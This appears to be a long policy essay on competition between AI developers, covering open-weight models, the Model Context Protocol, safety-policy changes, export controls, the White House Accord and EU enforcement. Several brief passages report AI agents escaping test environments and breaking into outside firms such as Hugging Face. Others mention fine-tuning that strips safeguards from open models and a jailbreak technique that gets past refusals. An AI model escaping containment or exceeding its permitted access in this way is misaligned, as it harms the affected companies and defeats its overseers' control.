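Open models are also used outside marketplaces. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They say this was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks's relative size, because the dates are almost five months apart in a fast-growing market, but open models are clearly being used on a commercial scale.

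Revenue shows nearly the opposite pattern. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since May 2025. Zhipu, one of the more successful Chinese developers, was on track for $1 billion. Part of the difference is that hosts, not developers, collect most of what people pay to use open models. Much of the rest comes from the difference in price. Suppose open models come to handle 95% of business queries, as one investor predicts, at 2 cents per query, and a leader handles the other 5% at $2.75 per query. The leader would still collect about 88% of the money. This assumes the leader can keep charging so much more, which depends on staying ahead on tasks that customers care about.

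Data on who uses these models is patchier. Besides Airbnb, the best-known American case is Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that the company has acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model. Companies have reason to play down such use, which two House committee chairs are investigating. Airbnb stressed that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Open models clearly appeal to governments because they can run them on their own systems without depending on a foreign service, but that appeal isn't evidence of how many have done so.

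### Whether leaders can still pay for the next round

OpenAI and Anthropic need revenue, or investors who expect it, to buy the compute for their next models. McGuire worries that they won't be able to justify spending billions on training if Chinese developers can copy the results for free. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) makes a similar point, that Chinese models offer "something like 90% of the capabilities" for a fraction of the cost.

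So far, open models have not visibly reduced the leaders' revenue. Anthropic's grew fastest while open models were becoming good enough for serious coding work. It might have grown faster without them, but the competition has not stopped Anthropic from raising money for chips. Even a short period of having a clearly better model can bring in a lot of money. At $65 billion a year, four months of revenue is more than $20 billion, though much of that goes to serving customers.

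Switching may also be harder for customers than benchmarks suggest. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. A leader can therefore keep some of its pricing power after an open model matches its scores.

The larger danger is to investors' expectations. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations that, according to Axios, depend on frontier AI staying "scarce, indispensable and lucrative". Investors pay for profits years ahead, so if they expect prices to fall, they could stop funding chips well before revenue drops.

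### A starting point for other followers

A developer that builds on an open model can skip pre-training. Anysphere, for example, did not have to train a large language model from scratch to compete with Anthropic in coding tools. Open weights also make distillation easier, because a follower can download a capable student model instead of training one.

Open weights help developers everywhere, including in the United States. The USCC credits Chinese developers with design and training methods that have become industry standards, so the leaders learn from them too. But small developers gain more, because the leaders already have better models than the ones being released.

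A developer who builds on open weights gets a finished model but not the means to make the next one. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source. Someone who builds on Kimi K3 can adapt it to legal work or customer service, but will probably have to wait for Moonshot to publish a successor when the frontier advances. Open weights therefore bring many companies close to the frontier but leave them dependent on the few that can train such models.

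### Losing control of a capability

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot ban an abusive user, fix a weak safeguard or take the copies back. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards fairly easily by training it further, as McGuire notes.

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by cutting hacking data from its training data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the user has to teach the model the missing skills rather than just get it to comply. But a capable model can learn them, and hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

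The cost of hardware limits misuse for a while. Few criminals own 20 H100s, and although they can rent them, a hosting company can refuse their business. But this barrier weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. If that still holds, a home computer will be able to do what Kimi K3 could do in July 2026 by around the middle of 2027.

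Followers' open-weight releases affect a leader even if it never publishes its own weights. Anthropic can decide who uses its strongest cyber model, but only until someone else releases the weights of an equally strong one. After that, its restrictions would no longer keep the capability from anyone else, while still applying to its own customers.

### Retreats from openness

A follower has less reason to publish its weights as it becomes more successful. Once it is well known and has many paying customers, it gains less from publicity and loses more when other companies host its models.

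Some developers have already become more restrictive. The developer website besthub.dev, which is not a strong source, reports that Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6-Plus closed and that MiniMax's license for M2.7 prohibits commercial use without written permission. Moonshot's licenses have become stricter as its models have improved. Meta, which did much to popularize open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, also seems to have kept its best model, Muse Wonder, closed. Amazon's Ergo is the leading American open model, which would not be true if Muse Wonder had public weights and were as good as Meta says.

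Beijing might also come to prefer closed models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" in the same speech in which he promoted open source. Dangerous capabilities are hard to monitor once anyone can download the models that have them.

The shortage of chips, however, gives Moonshot a reason to keep releasing weights. If the November rule leaves it with less compute to serve customers, it will need other companies' hardware even more to run its models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after the model went on sale, much the same schedule as for Kimi K3.

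### American open-weight releases

American companies publish open models too, but for different reasons. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family because customers who run their own models need chips, which Nvidia sells. OpenAI and Google offer open-weight families but keep their most capable models closed, so they can compete for cheap, routine work without giving away what they charge most for. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It was a response to Chinese open models in general, not to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced a day later. SpaceX's AI division published Grok Build the same week, but this is the software behind its coding agent, not a model.

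Such releases give the US government a way to reduce reliance on Chinese models without banning them. An American company that wants a cheap model it can run itself would have a domestic choice, and developers abroad might build on American technology. Chan thinks American developers would be making a mistake if they gave up on open weights. But an American alternative has to be good enough to switch to, and the best one in December was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

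A successful American open model would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic in much the same way as a Chinese one. The policy protects the country's position but does some harm to frontier companies, whose revenue pays for a good part of its lead.

### What open weights leave of a lead

Open weights do the most damage to a leader's exclusive control of capabilities that are already a few months old. The leader can no longer charge much for those capabilities, decide who has them or threaten to cut customers off. Open weights also weaken the leader's control over technical defaults.

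The leader still has the newest capabilities to itself for a few months at a time, and it can use a model internally before selling it. It also keeps its compute for experiments. Publishing Kimi K3 gave Moonshot access to other companies' chips for serving users, but not for research. If AI takes over more of the research, compute for experiments could be the leader's most valuable asset.

Open release erodes a company's lead in models more than a country's lead in chips. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 requires data center hardware, and McGuire says almost all the suitable chips come from American firms. When a business moves from Claude to Kimi on an American cloud, Anthropic loses a customer, but the cloud company still gets paid for its chips. That could change if Chinese chips become good enough to run the best open models at scale. LongCat 2.0, which Meituan trained without any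 Nvidia hardware, is an early sign that they might, although training one model takes far fewer chips than serving users worldwide.

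## How leading developers' practices become standards and law

Other developers and governments often use a leading company's existing practices as a starting point for standards and laws. Anthropic wrote a technical standard that its rivals adopted and a safety policy that legislators borrowed from. For about two months, it also decided who could use an unusually dangerous model. In 2026, a government quickly overruled the company.

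### The Model Context Protocol

A language model can look up a customer's order or open a file only if someone connects it to the software that holds the information. Until late 2024, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pair of AI product and service, so ten products and 200 services could need 2,000 connectors.

In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. The owner of a service sets up an MCP server, a small program that lists the available data and actions. An AI product reads the list through an MCP client and passes it to the model. When the model picks an action, the client sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. Any client can work with any server, so ten products and 200 services need only 210 pieces of software.

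Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced the MCP specification, software kits for developers and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Claude's desktop app supported MCP from the start, and the payments company Block was an early user.

OpenAI adopted its competitor's Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025, first in its toolkit for building agents, as TechRepublic reported at the time. Google and Microsoft had followed by June, according to Hugging Face's *MCP is at a Tipping Point* (2025). The project's own *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits by December 2025. Automated systems often download the same kit many times, so the download figure is a poor guide to how many people use MCP.

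The same month, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with Block and OpenAI. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts a good deal of widely used open-source software. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, each paid $350,000 for a top-level membership that gives them influence over the foundation's strategy and budget, The Stack reports. But MCP's existing maintainers, rather than the foundation's board, still make the technical decisions, so Anthropic gave up ownership with little immediate change in who decides what the standard contains.

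### Why rivals adopted MCP

Writing a protocol takes almost no compute, and having the most capable model explains little of MCP's success. OpenAI introduced function calling, which lets a model request an action from other software, in June 2023, 17 months before MCP. At the time, OpenAI had the leading model and far more users than Anthropic. Other developers copied the feature, but they still had to write their own connectors. The blogger ppaolo argues in *How Anthropic’s MCP Outshined OpenAI’s Function Calling* that someone could have built the same product as MCP in 2023, and credits its success to product design and distribution.

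Dash (2025), in *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0*, calls the MCP specification "kinda mid" and thinks what matters is that everyone adopted it.

Timing probably helped MCP. Dubach, in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, points to its five-month head start over A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. A head start helps because each service that supports a format makes it more useful to the next AI product. But A2A does a somewhat different job, and function calling had a much longer head start. Perhaps 2023 was too early, because models were not yet reliable enough at using tools for many companies to want hundreds of connections.

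MCP seems to have needed to be open to become a standard. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's rapid growth partly to its being open from the start. OpenAI could adopt it without paying Anthropic or asking permission, and would presumably have been much more reluctant if Anthropic could have withdrawn it later. Openness was probably not enough, though, because an unknown start-up could have published the same document and been ignored. Anthropic had enough customers to make the first servers worth building.

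A developer near the frontier can set a technical default, but MCP spread on terms that gave away most of the commercial advantage. A connector built for Claude also works for ChatGPT. MCP's weaknesses spread with it. Dubach lists poor credential protection and software vulnerabilities among the risks that remain despite MCP's wide adoption.

### From company policies to law

Safety norms took longer to spread and changed more as they spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months.

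The White House was collecting promises from developers at the same time. Fifteen companies had signed up by September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). They agreed to test their systems internally and externally before release, protect better against insider threats, and label AI-generated content. Anthropic's policy went further by stating in advance which capabilities would require which response.

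Three later documents took up that idea:

- The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One was China's Zhipu AI, so at least on paper the norm had reached a follower in a rival country.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
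- California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company publishes one | Company gives one to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary if needed | Company publishes one and must follow it |
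| Danger thresholds | Company sets them | Company sets them, for risks that include those the code lists | Company describes the ones it uses |
| If safeguards fall short | Company won't develop or deploy the model, "in the extreme" | Company proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable | No duty to stop |
| Outside evaluation | Company explains what role outsiders have, if any | Required, with exceptions | Company describes how it uses outside evaluators |
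| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report to the AI Office | Report to the state, usually within 15 days |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, calls company frameworks a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow such a framework.

The promise to stop carried over much less well. The EU code contains a version of it, but the developer decides which risks are acceptable. SB 53 does not include it. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry objected.

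Legislators also added provisions that the early company policies mostly lacked. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The leading developers supplied the format and much of the vocabulary but did not control the content.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, omitted that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently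 suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for external review. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

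Short leads help to explain why the pause was the commitment that Anthropic dropped. Open-weight models are about four months behind and American rivals are much closer, so a two-month pause could lose Anthropic its place among the American leaders, and a four-month pause could leave it selling a model no better than those anyone can download. Publishing a risk report does far less harm to its competitive position. A leader can keep a norm going by example when following it requires little sacrifice, but with leads this short, it can't easily do so when the norm requires a long delay.

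OpenAI made its commitments depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When several leading developers have such clauses, the least careful of them can influence how careful the others are.

The change drew criticism from people who had seen the pledge as a model for others. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

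SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU code gives a little more protection. Anthropic signed it, so the company has to judge a model's risks acceptable before going ahead, regardless of its own policy, though it still chooses the criteria.

### Project Glasswing

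A developer can publish a protocol or a safety policy without having the best model, but only the developer with the best model can decide who may use a new capability, at least until another developer has that capability too.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that other developers would soon have similar capabilities and might be less careful with them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

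Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners for Project Glasswing: three cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), two chip designers (Nvidia and Broadcom), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By June the partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

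The choice of partners made sense for the purpose, because a fix to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including people in countries without a partner. But Anthropic made the choice, and all 11 launch partners are American. Two of them, Google and Amazon, also supply much of Anthropic's compute. A foreign bank had as much reason as JPMorganChase to check its own systems, but it could not appeal to any public authority if Anthropic left it out.

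This power was temporary. Open-weight models trail by six or seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, so a company in this position probably has months rather than years to decide who gets a head start. Followers may need longer to match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

The US government became more involved within weeks. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). It is unclear how much Mythos Preview influenced these agreements. Anthropic expanded Glasswing after working for several weeks with the US government, among others. It announced the expansion on June 2, the same day President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system under which the government would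 see the most advanced models before their public release.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 widely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could use these models.

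Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. They describe fears in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to such models.

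The order's legal basis was new. Export control law usually deals with transfers of sensitive technology, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick extended it to the mere use of a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

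In late June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide the models to specified trusted partners. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. DW reports that Anthropic was to cooperate with the government on a protocol for its models, and that OpenAI had by then been asked to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

In April Anthropic decided who could use its strongest model, but in June a cabinet secretary made that decision instead, with a single letter and no new law. Anthropic's technical lead did not protect it and probably made it a target, because there is no need to restrict a model that is no better than those already available.

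Anthropic may still have influenced how the government acted. It had itself limited a model to vetted partners with Glasswing, and its warnings about Mythos Preview had given officials a reason to treat new models as a security matter. If so, Anthropic set part of the agenda, though it couldn't control what the government did.

Developers got a larger role again over the summer. On August 4 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and they agreed on a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models. The administration kept the text private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the objections of developers that were left out. In September a coalition asked President Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH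 AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

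1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

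The four layers don't set capability thresholds or specify when a company would hold a model back. The Accord has no penalties or timetable, although Trump called it "morally binding", but it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the Accord after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, according to Semafor and Politico reports relayed in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials also helped with the text. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya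 Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch.

Meta was not at the frontier when Zuckerberg wrote the draft. The following month, it released Muse Wonder, the model with which it says it caught up. Nvidia sells chips and doesn't compete to build the best model. Anthropic had one of the two strongest models but got much less of what it wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and the Accord includes nothing about slowing down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the Accord but described it as only "a start".

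Access to the president and a proposal he liked seem to have mattered more than capability. Trump had promised earlier the same day never to "stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*), and Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown. Compute may still have mattered indirectly, because Meta owns a great deal of it, Nvidia makes most of the world's supply, and companies that size get invited to the White House whether or not their models are the best.

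Recent accidents also influenced the agenda. The first layer singles out unintended hacking because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments. Without those incidents, an agreement drafted by Zuckerberg might well have covered something else.

The Accord gained deadlines in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If Congress later turns the Accord into law, those meetings may already have settled much of the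 detail.

### Whether leaders write rules to suit themselves

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal course of regulation, because companies care about the rules for their industry far more than the public does. Accusations of regulatory capture in AI take two forms, and the evidence for them differs.

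Leaders may want demanding rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Audits and safety teams have large fixed costs, and a start-up with a tenth of OpenAI's revenue would still need much the same tests for a comparable model. The best example so far is the unpublished review framework, which the largest developers helped to agree on. Smaller developers have to plan their releases around rules they can't read. SB 53 is evidence against this explanation, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic supported the bill even though it would have to comply and most smaller competitors would not.

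There is more evidence for the other form of capture, in which leaders keep the rules weak. The promise to stop lost its force between Anthropic's first policy and SB 53, and Anthropic then dropped it. The Accord leaves enforcement to the companies' own boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance has welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But this is not capture in the strict sense if the government wanted light rules anyway, as Trump's own statements suggest.

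Developers reply that they see new risks first, so rules written without them would deal with the wrong dangers. Mythos Preview is good evidence for this, because Anthropic's employees were using a model of that name six weeks before the announcement, and no outsider could have known what it would find in operating systems. The first safety frameworks also described tests for dangerous capabilities before any legislature required them.

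A company that sees a risk first may not act on it. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A developer can also share what it knows without writing the rules. It can give regulators its test results and let independent evaluators examine its models, as Anthropic did with METR, while someone else decides how much risk is acceptable. How well this works depends heavily on who chooses the evaluator and what happens after a bad report. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and its own board decides what to do with the findings.

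## Whether leading states can set rules for others

Anthropic and the White House both expect the country that leads in AI to write the rules for the rest. So far the United States has been much better at deciding who gets its chips and models than at persuading other countries to adopt its rules. Meanwhile the European Union and China are making their own rules without waiting to catch up.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

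Anthropic published *2028* on May 14, 2026, during President Trump's visit to China. Congress was debating chip controls at the time, The Decoder noted. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to be transforming economies and militaries.

In the first scenario, Washington has blocked chip smuggling, remote access and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so a capability that American developers release in 2028 doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese developers sell to little more than a few autocracies.

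In the second scenario, Washington has not acted. Chinese models are a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster at home. Abroad, Huawei and Alibaba data centers offer cheap models that are good enough for many customers, which gives Beijing influence over the countries that depend on them.

According to the paper, a lead helps the United States set rules in three ways. It gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set norms before China has the same systems. It makes the United States a more attractive partner, which enlarges the market for American AI and the coalition behind American norms, and the coalition then strengthens the lead. It also gives Washington leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

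| Step | Support that Anthropic gives |
|---|---|
| More compute produces better models | Argued, from the record of scaling and from Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages |
| Tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months | Partly argued. Anthropic cites an estimate that the US would have 11 times China's compute, but doesn't convert it into months |
| AI will be transformative by 2028 | Mostly assumed, with references to other essays |
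| Foreign customers will choose the most capable models | Mostly assumed, and the second scenario points the other way |
| Countries that use American AI will support American norms | Assumed |
| Beijing will cooperate more with a country that is far ahead | Assumed |

The formula for converting compute ratios into lags gives a rough check on the second step. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, a 12-month lead requires 50 times the follower's effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires 2,500 times. Having eleven times China's compute would alone give American developers a lead of only about seven months. For a 12-month lead, they would also need methods four or five times as efficient as China's, and for a 24-month lead, more than 200 times as efficient.

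The bottom of Anthropic's range is still plausible for some companies. A Chinese start-up with a hundredth of an American leader's compute should trail by more than a year if it cannot distill or copy, although DeepSeek's researchers expected a lag of only nine months without distillation. The top of the range seems to require either much slower software progress or a large boost from automated research that followers don't share. The November rule on remote access includes much of what Anthropic asked for, so models released in 2027 should show whether the lead grows.

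The claim that more capable models will win foreign customers is weaker. Anthropic calls intelligence the most important part of the competition because it drives adoption, yet in its second scenario China wins customers with slightly worse models that cost less. If China can win markets with cheap models that are a few months behind, it can probably win some with models that are a year behind, at least for work that last year's models already did well.

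### The company's interest and its critics

Anthropic would gain from all three of its main requests. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would weaken its competitors, and government promotion of American AI abroad would bring it customers. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns investors that copying could let competitors launch similar products at lower cost, according to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

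Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that stricter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that leaders set the rules, because in that case the leader's rules don't spread to its followers and may even help them catch up.

The official Chinese reply, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), focuses on motive and calls the paper closer to lobbying than to research. It cites a comparison in which generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. The newspaper, China's official science daily, has its own interest in the matter and doesn't discuss whether tighter controls would extend the American lead.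 The price difference is still relevant to whether foreign customers would choose American models.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a more probing reply in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objects to the deadline because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. This objection is somewhat weaker now than it was in May. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, which makes it harder to dismiss short timelines just because earlier ones slipped.

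Ding's doubts about the two scenarios are more relevant to rules. Both scenarios present American and Chinese AI as separate systems, each carrying its country's values, but companies mix them. Perplexity, an American search start-up, has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove censorship. Ding also quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that China can spread authoritarianism by exporting infrastructure, because the American-built internet did not liberalize China, Russia or Iran. If they are right, exporting American AI won't do much to spread democratic norms either.

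Anthropic cares whose models spread partly because of safety. It cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common technique was used to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This gives customers a good reason to prefer American models, but it doesn't show that their governments would adopt American rules.

### How the EU regulates models it does not make

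The European Union has no developer at the frontier, but since August 2, 2026 it has had more formal power over general-purpose models than the US government. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the European Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Refusing a request for information is itself an offense, according to The Next Web.

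The EU's power to set rules for others comes from its customers. A company that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow European rules, and it may follow them everywhere if running two versions of its business would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It is strongest when a product is hard to vary by region. A developer trains a model once for the whole world, so a safety test that the EU requires before release also benefits customers in Brazil, whereas a privacy setting is easier to offer only in Europe.

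In an early case, Italy got OpenAI to change ChatGPT, although OpenAI was the clear leader at the time and Italy had no comparable model. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about a month later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training.

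The Commission's first large test concerns AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and three other firms. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies and could open formal proceedings that month. A developer with $65 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of almost $2 billion, and losing its European customers would probably cost it more.

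A large market gives a regulator power over what companies sell, but less over what they do before selling anything. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If the Commission loses that argument, its rules will apply to products but not to some of the riskiest work. The gap would grow if leading companies used their best models internally for months and sold only older ones.

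Companies can also keep their products out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation. How much this hurts Europe depends on the alternatives. When several developers are within a few months of one another, a company that leaves loses customers to its competitors, so the EU is in a strong position. If one country's developers were two years ahead of everyone else, losing their models would hurt European businesses far more, and the Commission would find it harder to insist on its rules. A long lead could therefore weaken the EU's rules even if it didn't help spread American ones.

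Enforcement also takes staff and political will. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail. In November 2025 it also proposed delaying the act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to as late as December 2027, partly because of worries about European competitiveness. This suggests that being behind can weaken a regulator's confidence even when its legal powers are intact.

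Open-weight models are also hard to regulate because the European Commission can fine a developer but cannot recall copies of its model. A fine based on turnover is a weak deterrent to a developer that has little revenue and no European office.

### China's governance body

China is trying to gain influence over the rules through international institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds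 Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

By November 9, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify its treaty, according to the Chinese foreign ministry (曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect, so it still needed two more. WAICO had a headquarters but was not yet operating and had not issued any standards.

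Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains what the treaty allows. Its members are to coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, help one another build capacity, and encourage open-source development. It covers only civilian AI. A council makes decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting, and two thirds of the membership makes a quorum. With 38 members, 26 would be a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. (Magliveras's figure of 13 votes for the original 29 members is one too low.)

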